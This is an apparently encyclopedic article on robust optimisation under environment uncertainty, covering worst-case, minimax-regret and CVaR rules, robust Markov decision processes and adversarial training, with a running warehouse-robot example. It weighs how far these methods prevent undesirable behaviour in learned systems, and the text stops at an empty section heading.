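# Robust optimisation under environment uncertainty, and its limits as a way to prevent undesirable behaviour in learned systems

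## Choosing a solution when the environment is unknown

Robust optimisation is a method for choosing between options when some of the facts that determine the outcome are unknown. The user specifies which cases are possible and looks for the option with the best worst-case result across them. Ordinary optimisation looks for the best option under a single description of the facts, typically the expected one. Engineers use robust optimisation to design load-bearing structures and plan production, and investors use it to spread money across risky assets. Machine learning researchers also use it, and some have proposed it as a way to make learned systems safe.

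### The ordinary learning problem

Almost all machine learning algorithms attack the same abstract problem, according to Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. There is a feasible set Θ of candidate solutions and an objective function f that scores each of them, and the algorithm should return a solution θ in Θ that makes f(θ) as large as possible. What a solution is depends on the task. If the task is to predict a number Y from a measurement X, θ is a prediction rule and the objective can be the negative of the mean squared error:

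f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²]

E is the average over every case the predictor might be given. In reinforcement learning, a system makes a sequence of decisions and collects rewards. There, θ is a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation), and f(θ) is usually the expected return, which is the average total reward with later rewards counting for less.

Nobody can compute this f directly. The average runs over a distribution of cases that the designer does not have. What the designer has is a finite number m of recorded cases, and from those the algorithm computes a stand-in:

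f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The stand-in can be close to the truth or far from it, and the algorithm has no access to the true f(θ) for any θ.

The environment is everything outside the learned system that determines what its actions lead to, including the distribution of its inputs. The objective can be written as f(θ, e), the score of solution θ in environment e. If e were known, learning would reduce to ordinary optimisation, which might be computationally hard but would have a known objective. In practice, the data give only partial information about e. A small sample may misrepresent the environment it came from, and more data will reduce that error. However, more data from the same source will not help when conditions differ from those in the data, as in a warehouse that freezes in January when every recording was made in July.

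### A delivery robot on three floors

For example, a hypothetical warehouse robot carries parcels at one of three speeds, and its deliveries per hour depend on the state of the floor.

| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor | Icy floor | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 1 | 8.95 | 1 |
| Medium | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7.65 | 4 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The three speeds are the solutions and the three floors are the environments. The averages assume that the floor is dry with probability 0.80, wet with probability 0.15 and icy with probability 0.05, so the average for Fast is 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.95. A designer who trusts these probabilities and wants the most deliveries in the long run picks Fast.

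Now suppose the designer does not trust them, or has none. He or she may still be willing to say which floors are possible. That list is the uncertainty set, the set of environments that the designer treats as possible, and robust optimisation picks the solution whose worst result over it is best. In symbols, with U for the uncertainty set, the designer solves

maximise over θ in Θ: the minimum over e in U of f(θ, e)

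The worst results are 1, 4 and 5, so the choice is Slow.

The two choices agree only when ice is very likely. If the designer raises the probability of ice and keeps dry and wet floors in their original proportion, Medium overtakes Fast on average once ice is about 34% likely, and Slow has the best average only above about 74%. The worst-case choice doesn't depend on these probabilities, but it does depend on which environments are in the set. Without ice, the worst results become 6, 7 and 5, which makes Medium the robust choice.

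Some rules fall between these extremes. A designer can try to keep regret small, where regret is how far a solution falls short of the best one for the environment that turns up. Alternatively, the designer can try to improve the average over a specified worst fraction of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### What the user wants to rule out

The table records only deliveries, though the warehouse owner presumably also cares whether the robot runs into people. Undesirable behaviour is anything measurable that the user of a learned system wants it not to do. Examples of such measures are collisions per hour, or episodes of dangerously low blood sugar in a patient whose insulin doses a program sets. This definition excludes behaviour that the user never considered, which Thomas and colleagues also explicitly exclude from their framework.

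A learning algorithm can produce undesirable behaviour without any incentive to do so. Two solutions may have the same score while only one causes harm, and the algorithm might return either. The score may also be correlated with harm in a way nobody anticipated. For example, a faster robot delivers more parcels and plausibly hits more people, so an algorithm that maximises deliveries will tend to return the most harmful speed.

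A user who wants to prevent this has two traditional tools. A hard constraint removes solutions from the feasible set. The user defines h(θ) as the amount of undesirable behaviour that θ causes, sets a threshold ε for the largest acceptable amount, and allows only solutions with h(θ) ≤ ε. A soft constraint keeps the feasible set unchanged and subtracts a penalty from the objective, so the algorithm maximises f(θ) − λh(θ), where the trade-off weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ = 2, one collision per hour offsets two deliveries per hour, so a solution that hits people can still be chosen if it makes enough deliveries.

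Not knowing the environment is a problem for the hard constraint as well as the objective, because h also depends on the environment. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that controls a robot. The user would like Θ to contain only networks that never harm a human, but typically cannot tell whether a given network will do so, and therefore cannot specify the set. An exception is control engineering, where some algorithms keep a system out of a predefined set of unsafe states, either with certainty or with high probability. These can work well for a user who knows the problem in detail.

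### From Wald's rule to robust optimisation

The worst-case rule is much older than its use in machine learning. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated all of statistics as making decisions when the truth is unknown, and traced the basic ideas to an article he published in 1939. One of his simplest cases is a batch of manufactured units, an unknown proportion of which are defective. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the inspector must accept or reject the batch from a sample, and the better decision depends on that unknown proportion.

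Wald supposed that the experimenter knows only a class Ω to which the true distribution F belongs. Each decision procedure δ has a risk r(F, δ), the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of the observations, and this risk varies with F. An experimenter who knows how probable each F is should minimise the average risk. Wald thought that in many problems these probabilities do not exist, and that where they do, the experimenter usually does not know them. For those situations he proposed the minimax rule, which selects the δ whose largest risk over Ω is smallest. The rule is called maximin when outcomes are expressed as gains instead of losses, as in the robot's table.

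His defence of the rule was rather tepid. He compared the problem to John von Neumann's two-person games, with Nature choosing F and the experimenter choosing δ, each without knowing the other's choice. He admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, and argued only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did. He also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax solution is the best solution on average for some particular set of probabilities, which he called least favourable. For the robot, a probability of 1 on ice is least favourable. A designer who picks Slow by the worst-case rule therefore makes the same choice as one who averages and is certain of ice, even if the first designer puts the chance of ice at 5%.

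Soyster (1973) introduced the idea to mathematical programming, the study of finding the best plan subject to constraints, in a short technical note, *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. A linear programme normally treats the amount of each resource that each activity uses as known. Soyster let each activity's resource use be any point in a convex set, and counted a plan as feasible only if total use stayed within the available resources for every choice of points from those sets.

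Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, called Soyster's setting the most conservative version of the approach and built a general theory. They assumed that a problem's data belong to an uncertainty set and required the constraints to hold for every member of that set. The data might be uncertain because they lie in the future, like next year's demand, or because nobody can measure them exactly, like the pressure in a remote place. Even with perfect data, a factory may only be able to make a part to within 5% of the computed size. They had in mind constraints like those in a chemical plant, where one stage cannot consume more material than earlier stages have produced, and a plan that breaks this balance can stop the whole process.

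Wald's rule maximises the worst result, whereas Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's theory is mainly about constraints that must always hold. Wald's rule can be put in that form by choosing θ and a number t to maximise t, subject to f(θ, e) ≥ t for every e in U. In the robot's table, the largest possible t is 5, and only Slow achieves it.

An uncertainty set with infinitely many members gives a problem with infinitely many constraints, which often cannot be solved efficiently. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that when the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid, the worst-case version (the "robust counterpart") of several common classes of problem is an ordinary problem that existing algorithms can solve. Laurent El Ghaoui and his co-workers developed the same approach in parallel, mainly for semidefinite programmes, in which the unknown is a matrix. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas,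 Brown and Caramanis, 2010) credits the surge of interest that followed to this work of the late 1990s, faster computers and better algorithms for convex problems. It contrasts the field with stochastic optimisation, which starts from a probability distribution over the unknown data. In the robot's case, stochastic optimisation needs the probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, while robust optimisation needs only the list of floors.

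### Robustness as a form of safety

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) classifies the work that reinforcement learning researchers had built up by the 2010s on systems that could damage themselves or others. It defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning or afterwards. The "and/or" means that the definition covers two rather different aims. Some of the methods surveyed change how the system explores while it learns, for example by having it ask a teacher for advice. Others, including the worst-case criterion, change what the system optimises.

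García and Fernández distinguish two kinds of worst case, one of which is bad luck in an environment whose probabilities the designer knows. They reproduce a 1994 example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another has 310 (leaving out a small term that both share). The first can return as little as 44, while the second always returns 310. Heger's criterion selects the second policy despite its lower average.

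The other kind concerns ignorance of the environment itself, and here robust optimisation enters reinforcement learning in its own form. A system often learns a model of how its actions change the world and then plans as if the model were correct. But the model comes from noisy or scanty data, and in a physical system an error in it can be fatal. The remedy is to treat the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next situation after each action, as lying somewhere in an uncertainty set P, and to look for the policy π that solves

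maximise over π: the minimum over p in P of the expected return of π under p

A sequential problem of this form is a robust Markov decision process. It has the same structure as the robot's problem, except that we choose a policy instead of a speed, and the uncertainty is over a set of transition models instead of a list of floors.

In their survey, García and Fernández judge the worst-case criterion too restrictive in general, since it gives full weight to severe events that may never occur. They describe a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which a worst-case learner in a simulated world with a cliff became so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good. Both remarks concern bad luck in a known environment. The survey also lists a constrained criterion, under which the system maximises its expected return while keeping some other quantity below a bound, much like the threshold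 ε.

Thomas and colleagues reject robust methods as a remedy for undesirable behaviour. They object that most such methods need a small set of possible environments that includes the true one, and that robustness does not settle how much performance to give up for a given reduction in harm.

The worst-case rule picks Slow for the robot, which is probably also the speed that hurts the fewest people, but this agreement depends on the particular numbers in the table. Suppose better tyres let Fast make 6 deliveries an hour on ice. Its worst result is then 6, against 4 for Medium and 5 for Slow, and the rule picks Fast however many people it hits. The user could add collisions to the objective with some weight λ, or require that collisions stay below ε on every floor in the set, but either step needs information that the table does not contain. Wald had already noted that errors can differ in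 kind, with one causing deaths and another only financial loss, and that it may then be desirable to bound one part of the risk separately. A guarantee about the worst result covers only what the designer chose to score, in the environments the designer chose to list, so it may not keep a learned system from behaviour its user wants to rule out.

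## The case for optimising against the worst environment

Advocates of robust optimisation argue that a worst-case guarantee is worth having despite its limits, because it doesn't require knowing how likely each environment is and because a plan that ignores small errors can fail badly.

### A bound that needs no probabilities

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let θ_R be the robust solution, e* the true environment, and V the worst result of θ_R over the uncertainty set U. If e* is in U, then

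f(θ_R, e*) ≥ min over e in U of f(θ_R, e) = V

V ≥ min over e in U of f(θ, e), for every other θ in Θ

True performance is at least V because the minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any of its members. No other solution has a higher guaranteed value, because θ_R is defined as the solution that maximises this minimum. The warehouse robot at its slow speed, for instance, will make at least 5 deliveries an hour on any of the three floors. Similarly, if a constraint h(θ, e) ≤ ε holds for every e in U, it holds for e*. The proof depends entirely on the assumption that e* is in U, and a later section examines whether users can meet it.

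Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in their textbook *Robust Optimization*, argue that stochastic optimisation suits a problem only if the unknown data are really random, the user can identify their distribution, and a probabilistic guarantee means something to the people affected. A call centre plausibly meets these conditions. It handles thousands of calls, so it can estimate how waiting times vary, and a 1% chance of a long wait means that about 1% of callers will be unhappy. A pension fund does not meet the third condition, even with a perfect model of the stock market, because each saver goes through retirement once, so good and bad outcomes don't average out for that person.

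Measurement error is harder still to describe with probabilities. The yield of a particular machine is a fixed number that somebody has measured imprecisely. The user may know how measurements scatter around a true value, but needs to know how likely each true value is given the measurement. Bayesian statisticians calculate this by assuming a prior distribution, which the user would then have to justify. When many quantities are unknown together, learning their joint distribution from data takes an unrealistic number of observations unless the user can assume a simple form for it. Often the user can defend only an interval around each measured value, and robust optimisation can use such intervals.

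Engineers had similar reasons for considering worst cases. As Ben-Tal and colleagues recount, designers of feedback amplifiers in the 1930s developed the idea of a stability margin, which is how much the feedback gain can change before the system becomes unstable. In the late 1980s, critics objected that the usual stochastic methods for controlling large systems could not guarantee any such margin. They considered some parameter values too dangerous to allow even at low probability. Bridge builders also allow a margin when they make bars 30% to 50% thicker than the calculation requires. A robust optimiser can add such a margin by enlarging the uncertainty set. This is more awkward with a single probability distribution, because probabilities must sum to 1 and giving one scenario more weight means giving others less.

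In their textbook, Ben-Tal and colleagues treat the worst case as the right criterion when three conditions hold. The user must commit to a decision before learning the true data. The user must be responsible for the consequences only while the data stay in the uncertainty set. The constraints must also be hard, meaning that even a small violation is unacceptable for any data in that set. Ben-Tal and colleagues regard stochastic and robust optimisation as complementary, and they argue for the worst case mainly in problems that meet these conditions.

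### What small errors do to an optimal plan

Small errors in the data can do large damage, as in the textbook's introductory example. A company makes a drug from an active ingredient that it can extract from either of two raw materials. The ingredient costs $10,000 per gram from material I and $9,995 from material II, so the optimal plan buys only material II and makes a profit of $8,820 on a budget of $100,000. But the ingredient content of material II may be 2% higher or lower than its label, compared with 0.5% for material I. If the content is 2% lower, the company makes 2% less of the drug after paying for the material, and its profit falls by 21% to $6,929.

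The robust plan buys only material I and earns $8,295 whatever the content turns out to be. That is about 6% less than the optimal plan earns if the labels are exact. But if strong and weak batches are equally likely, the plan based on material II averages less than $7,900, so the robust plan is better even on average. A planner who knew those probabilities and maximised expected profit would do at least as well on average as the robust plan. The example is therefore a reason to account for label errors, but not a reason to plan for the worst case instead of averaging over them.

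Real problems can be far more fragile. NETLIB is a public library of linear programmes, some from real applications, that researchers use to test solvers. One of its problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.387405, and most of the weights are numbers like −8.598819. These are probably measurements or forecasts, and are very unlikely to be accurate to more than three or four digits.

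The reported optimal solution satisfies this constraint with nothing to spare, and the way it does so explains the fragility. One term, whose weight is exactly 1, contributes about +104,958. The others add up to about −104,935, which leaves the required 23.4. An error of 0.1% in the negative terms can therefore change the sum by about 105, which is 4.5 times the whole right-hand side. Ben-Tal and colleagues accordingly report a worst-case violation of 450%. With independent random errors of up to 0.1% the constraint fails half the time, and it fails by more than 150% with probability 0.18. (An earlier account, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, gives the size of the error as 0.01%, but the arithmetic only works for 0.1%.)

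To find out how common this is, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 NETLIB problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. They had no record of which coefficients were uncertain, so they treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equality constraint or equalled a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and as uncertain otherwise. They then applied random errors of 0.01% to the uncertain coefficients and checked whether each problem's ordinary optimal solution still satisfied the constraints.

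In 13 of the 90 problems, the ordinary solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In 6 of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%, about 20 million times the relative error in the data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed robust solutions for the fragile problems. Protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times those in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1%. They were surprised that the robust solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality".

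The study is good evidence that errors too small to notice can make an optimal solution worthless, and that a nearby solution may avoid the problem while being almost as good. However, the uncertainty is a guess based on how the digits look. The ordinary solution also stayed under the 50% mark in the other 77 problems, so the danger is far from universal. And the finding that little is lost by switching solutions applies to tiny errors, whereas the uncertainty about where a robot will operate or what a patient will eat is much larger.

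### How the worst case becomes an ordinary constraint

When a linear constraint must hold across an infinite uncertainty set, the requirement usually reduces to a single formula. Take the constraint aᵀx ≤ b, where x is the plan and a is a list of coefficients that the user knows only roughly. Let ā be the best estimate of a, and suppose that

a = ā + Pu, with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ρ

The vector u is the unknown error, ‖u‖₂ is its length, and the matrix P translates it into errors in the coefficients. The possible values of a then fill an ellipsoid around ā, and ρ sets its size. Substituting gives

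aᵀx = āᵀx + uᵀ(Pᵀx)

Only the last term depends on the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most ‖u‖₂ ‖Pᵀx‖₂, and so at most ρ‖Pᵀx‖₂. It reaches this value when u has length ρ and points in the same direction as Pᵀx. The constraint therefore holds for every a in the ellipsoid exactly when

āᵀx + ρ‖Pᵀx‖₂ ≤ b

This is the robust counterpart of the constraint. It adds a safety margin to the ordinary constraint, and the margin is larger for plans that rely heavily on poorly known coefficients.

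For example, suppose a robot carries 10 parcels of about 2 kg and 10 of about 3 kg. Parcels of the same type weigh the same, and each type's weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10%. The estimated load is 50 kg. With ρ = 1 and the errors of 0.2 kg and 0.3 kg on the diagonal of P, Pᵀx is (2, 3), whose length is √13 ≈ 3.6, so the robust load is 53.6 kg. If the uncertainty set is instead a box, both types can be at their heaviest together, so the margin is 2 + 3 = 5 kg and the load is 55 kg. A robot with a 54 kg limit may therefore carry the parcels under the ellipsoid but not under the box.

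The extra term is convex, so the problem stays in a class (conic quadratic programmes) that standard algorithms solve with roughly as much computation as a linear programme of similar size. If linear inequalities define the uncertainty set, the robust counterpart is itself a linear programme. Nonlinear problems can be harder. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that with quadratic constraints, even a box-shaped uncertainty set can make the robust counterpart NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In such cases they recommend solving a stricter but easier problem. Its solutions may perform less well, but they all satisfy the true robust constraints. For a box, the stricter problem excludes only plans that would fail if the errors were up to π/2, or about 1.6, times as large.

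Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) illustrate the method with an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring so that the antenna's response stays between 0.9 and 1 in a band of wanted directions and is as small as possible in most others. No one can build the weights exactly, so they test each design on 100 simulated antennas with random errors in the weights. The table gives the largest response in the unwanted directions, as a range over the simulated antennas.

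| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

With no errors, the ordinary design is the best of the three by a factor of more than three, but the antenna would be useless if built. The cause must be cancellation, as in PILOT4. An error of 0.1% can produce a response of 97 only if the contributions of the rings, ignoring their signs, add up to about 97,000 or more. The robust designs avoid weights that produce such large, cancelling contributions, and their performance barely changes even at errors of 2%, though they were designed for errors of only 0.1%.

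In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use an investment example to show what can happen when the true environment lies outside the uncertainty set. There are 150 shares, and those with higher expected returns are also riskier. Putting all the money into the share with the highest expected return gives an average return of 20%, but loses 9% half the time. The robust counterpart, with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set of size 1.5, spreads the money equally across all the shares and has a worst-case return of 15% over that set.

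In the simulations, each share's return was a full error bar above or below its estimate, which put every simulated market outside the ellipsoid. The 15% bound therefore didn't apply, and the robust portfolio returned less than that in some runs. But it made at least 11% in all 3,600 runs, because 150 independent errors mostly cancel. So the shortfall can be small even when the guarantee's premise is false. This depended on the errors being independent, which robust optimisation gives no reason to expect.

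### Decisions in sequence

In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are uncertain. Researchers have studied these processes since the 1970s and have applied them to problems such as medical decisions, hospital operations and energy systems. A process usually has far too many policies to check one by one, and each policy may have a different worst transition model.

Ordinary sequential problems avoid this search with a recursion due to Richard Bellman. Let v(s) be the best expected return from state s, where a state is a situation that the system can be in. Let r(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let γ, a number below 1, discount later rewards. The robust version adds a minimum to Bellman's equation:

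v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

The sum runs over the next states s′, and P(s, a) is the set of probability distributions over them that the designer thinks possible. If each P(s, a) has only one member, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

An algorithm solves the equation by starting with a guess for v and updating it repeatedly. Suppose that the warehouse robot stands at the foot of a ramp, that γ is 0.9, and that the current estimates are 10 for reaching the delivery point and 0 for getting stuck. The ramp carries no penalty and probably works 90% of the time, but the true figure could be from 60% to 95%. A detour carries a penalty of 2 and works between 97% and 99% of the time, with 98% as the best estimate.

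| Action | Using the best estimate | Using the worst probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.9 × 0.90 × 10 = 8.10 | 0.9 × 0.60 × 10 = 5.40 |
| Detour | −2 + 0.9 × 0.98 × 10 = 6.82 | −2 + 0.9 × 0.97 × 10 = 6.73 |

The ordinary update chooses the ramp and sets the value of this state to 8.10, while the robust update chooses the detour and sets it to 6.73. The algorithm applies the robust update to every state, then repeats with the new values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 44 passes reduce it a hundredfold. The final value of the starting state is a lower bound on the policy's expected return under every transition model in the set, which extends the guarantee from the start of this section to a sequence of decisions.

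### Why the shape of the set matters

The robust update takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is valid only if the worst probabilities for one state and action can occur together with the worst probabilities for all the others. An uncertainty set with this property is called (s, a)-rectangular. For such sets, the recursion finds an optimal policy, and there is always an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, regardless of the past. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, credit the main results on these sets to two 2005 papers, by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

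An example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows what rectangularity may discard. From a starting state, the system moves to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0, then returns to the start. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. If the designer treats the two actions separately, the worst case has both of them leading to the bad state, and every policy is worth 0. But no single value of p makes both actions certain to lead there. A policy that tosses a fair coin between them reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 its value is 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37.

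An s-rectangular set keeps such links between actions in the same state and treats only the states separately. The recursion still works, although the best policy may have to randomise, as in the example. Ho and colleagues note that these sets are less conservative and typically give better policies when the designer estimates the set from data. They also report that, for several common kinds of set, their algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary methods.

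Links between different states are a much bigger obstacle. Suppose the grip of the robot's tyres is unknown but the same on every ramp in the warehouse. A recursion that treats each state separately would use the worst grip for each ramp, even if those values contradict each other. Avoiding this requires finding one transition model that is worst for the whole journey. The expected return multiplies probabilities along each path, so it is not a convex function of them. If one step succeeds with probability p and the next with probability 1 − p, the chance of completing both is p(1 − p), which is smallest at the ends of the range of p. With many linked unknowns, each of exponentially many combinations of extreme values can be a separate local minimum.

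Wolfram Wiesemann and co-workers proved in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard for general sets even when the policy is fixed. In the worst case, a designer may be unable to compute what a finished policy guarantees, let alone find the best policy. Optimal policies for general sets may also need to randomise and use the full history. In more recent work cited by Ho and colleagues, Grand-Clément and co-workers found that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones for which this kind of recursion works without further restrictions on the rewards.

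A designer can avoid this difficulty by replacing a linked set with a larger rectangular one that contains it. If the true environment was in the original set, it is also in the larger one, so the lower bound remains valid. The bound may be much lower, though, as it was when 2.37 became 0, which is partly why sequential decisions are harder than linear programmes. As Ben-Tal and colleagues show, links between the errors in different constraints don't affect the robust solution of a linear programme, because a fixed plan has to satisfy each constraint for every value its coefficients can take.

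### Adversarial training

The best-known use of the min–max idea in machine learning is adversarial training. By 2014, researchers had found that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make an otherwise accurate neural network misclassify it. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and co-workers framed the defence as a robust optimisation problem. For an image x with the correct label y, they let an attacker add any change δ that alters each pixel by at most r, and trained the network to solve

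minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of the maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. An environment is a rule that changes each pixel of every image by at most r, and the uncertainty set contains all such rules. Since a rule can change each image independently of the others, the highest average loss under any rule equals the average of each image's highest possible loss. The same kind of separation makes rectangular sets manageable.

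For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact formula. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of wᵀx, it is correct when y·wᵀx is positive. The worst change reduces y·wᵀx by r times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For 1,000 pixels with weights of ±0.1, that sum is 100, so changing every pixel by 0.03 can shift the score by 3. This helps to explain how invisible changes can have large effects. If the attacker is instead limited by the length of δ, the reduction is r‖w‖₂, the same as the safety margin of the linear constraint. Ben-Tal and colleagues observe that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, can also be interpreted as maximising robustness to a special kind of uncertainty.

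Deep networks have no such formula. Madry and co-workers approximated the inner maximum by starting from a random change within the limits, adjusting it step by step in the direction that increases the loss, and bringing it back within the limits whenever it exceeded them. They then updated the network's weights on the altered images. Searches from many random starting points ended at similar losses, which they took as a sign that other attacks of this type would not raise the loss much further.

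That is encouraging evidence, but it is weaker than the guarantee that opened this section. The search finds a bad change but cannot show that it is the worst, so the true worst-case loss may be higher than the loss it finds. For hard problems, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend the opposite kind of approximation, which may overestimate the worst case but does not underestimate it. Later researchers developed methods that compute an upper bound on the inner maximum, which restores a guarantee for the images they check. The training objective also still averages over images, so the designer depends on the training data being representative, as in ordinary learning.

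## The case for regret or probability in place of the plain worst case

Under the plain worst-case rule, a single very bad environment can determine which solution is chosen. Some critics would still consider many environments but compare solutions differently. One option is regret, which measures how far a solution falls short of the best achievable result in each environment. Another is to use probabilities to average a solution's results, either over all environments or over only the worst of them.

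### Regret and hopeless environments

In symbols, the regret of a solution θ in an environment e is:

regret(θ, e) = (maximum over θ′ in Θ of f(θ′, e)) − f(θ, e)

The minimax regret rule selects the solution whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) credits the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1951, a year after Wald's book.

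For the warehouse robot, the best achievable results are 10 deliveries an hour on a dry floor, 7 on a wet floor and 5 on ice. The regrets are therefore:

| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor | Icy floor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Medium ranks first, and Slow, which the worst-case rule selected, ranks last. Slow makes one more delivery an hour than Medium on ice but three fewer on a dry floor.

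The case for regret is clearest when no choice can succeed in one of the environments. Suppose the designer adds a flooded floor, on which every speed makes 0 deliveries. Every speed now has a worst result of 0, so the worst-case rule cannot rank them, and a robot that never moves does equally well by that rule. The regrets on the flooded floor are all 0, so Medium is still best by the regret rule. It seems wrong for the flooded floor to influence the choice, since the outcome there is the same at every speed.

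The worst-case rule can choose a poor policy even when there is no tie to break. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, policy A scores 0 in both environments, while policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule selects A, giving up 100 in the first environment to avoid losing 1 in the second. The largest regret is 100 for A and 1 for B, so minimising the largest regret selects B.

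The same problem arises in prediction when some data are noisier than others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, consider a learner whose test data are an unknown reweighting of the training data, from a known family of reweightings, and seek low regret across that family. For example, suppose the records at hospital A are so unreliable that the lowest achievable error there is 30%, compared with 5% at hospital B. One predictor has errors of 30% at A and 25% at B, and another has 32% and 6%. The worst-case rule selects the first predictor, because 30% is less than 32%, but the first predictor's largest regret is 20 percentage points, against 2 for the second.

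Regret also has drawbacks. Minimising it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance. Medium makes only 4 deliveries an hour on ice, and if a hospital ward needs 5, the designer should care about the worst result rather than the regret. The choice can also depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose the manufacturer offers a Turbo speed that makes 14 deliveries an hour on a dry floor and none on the other two. Turbo has a largest regret of 7, so the rule rejects it. But its availability raises Medium's largest regret to 6 and leaves Fast's at 4, so the rule now selects Fast instead of Medium. Many decision theorists find this reversal unreasonable, and the plain worst-case rule avoids it. Finally, calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable result in every environment, which a designer usually doesn't.

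### Averages and bad tails

Domain randomisation is the usual way to train a policy for many environments. The designer builds a simulator with adjustable features, such as friction or object positions, randomises these features for each training run, and maximises the average return. Dennis and colleagues compare it to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to cases when there is no reason to think any of them more likely. If the three floors are equally likely, the robot averages 5.67 with Fast, 6.33 with Medium and 5 with Slow.

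Medium is again the best choice, but this result depends on how the designer divides up the cases. If the list contains dry concrete, dry tile and dry wood as separate floors, with the same results on each, Fast averages 7.4 and Medium 7.0. Splitting a floor this way does not change the worst result or the largest regret.

An average can also hide a rare disaster, since enough good cases will outweigh it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses this by averaging only over a stated worst fraction of cases. Take the designer's original probabilities, 0.80 for dry, 0.15 for wet and 0.05 for icy. For Fast, the worst fifth of cases consists of all the icy and wet ones, so its CVaR is

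(0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 6) / 0.20 = 4.75

The same calculation gives 6.25 for Medium and 5 for Slow, so Medium scores highest. Slow is best for fractions below 7.5%, Medium from there to 35%, and Fast above that. CVaR equals the worst case when the fraction is 5% or less, and moves towards the ordinary average as the fraction rises to 100%.

One objection, which also applies to stochastic optimisation, is that the designer may not know the probabilities. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about chance constraints, which require a solution to avoid undesirable behaviour with at least a stated probability.

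This reply is weaker against CVaR than against a plain average. The average over the worst fifth equals the lowest average that changing the probabilities can produce, as long as no case becomes more than five times as likely as before. For Fast, the worst such change raises ice to 0.25 and wet floors to 0.75, and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 6 is again 4.75. CVaR is therefore a kind of distributionally robust optimisation, in which the members of the uncertainty set are probability distributions. It protects a designer who underestimated the chance of ice by a factor of five, but not one who set that chance to zero, because the upper limit of five times the original probability is then also zero.

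A designer with no probabilities could assume the least favourable ones. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, do this for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Assuming the least favourable probabilities leads back to Wald's worst-case rule if the designer measures performance, and to minimax regret if the designer measures regret.

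Thomas and colleagues criticise CVaR and other risk measures for different reasons. They accept that these methods typically don't need detailed knowledge of the problem, but object that users cannot specify which behaviours to prevent, and that the methods typically give no practical guarantee about the solutions they return. The first objection applies more to the usual algorithms than to the measure itself, because a designer could in principle compute the CVaR of the robot's collisions instead of its deliveries. The second is harder to answer, because the worst 5% of 200 recorded trials is only 10 trials, and an average over so few may be far from the true value.

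### Training where regret is highest

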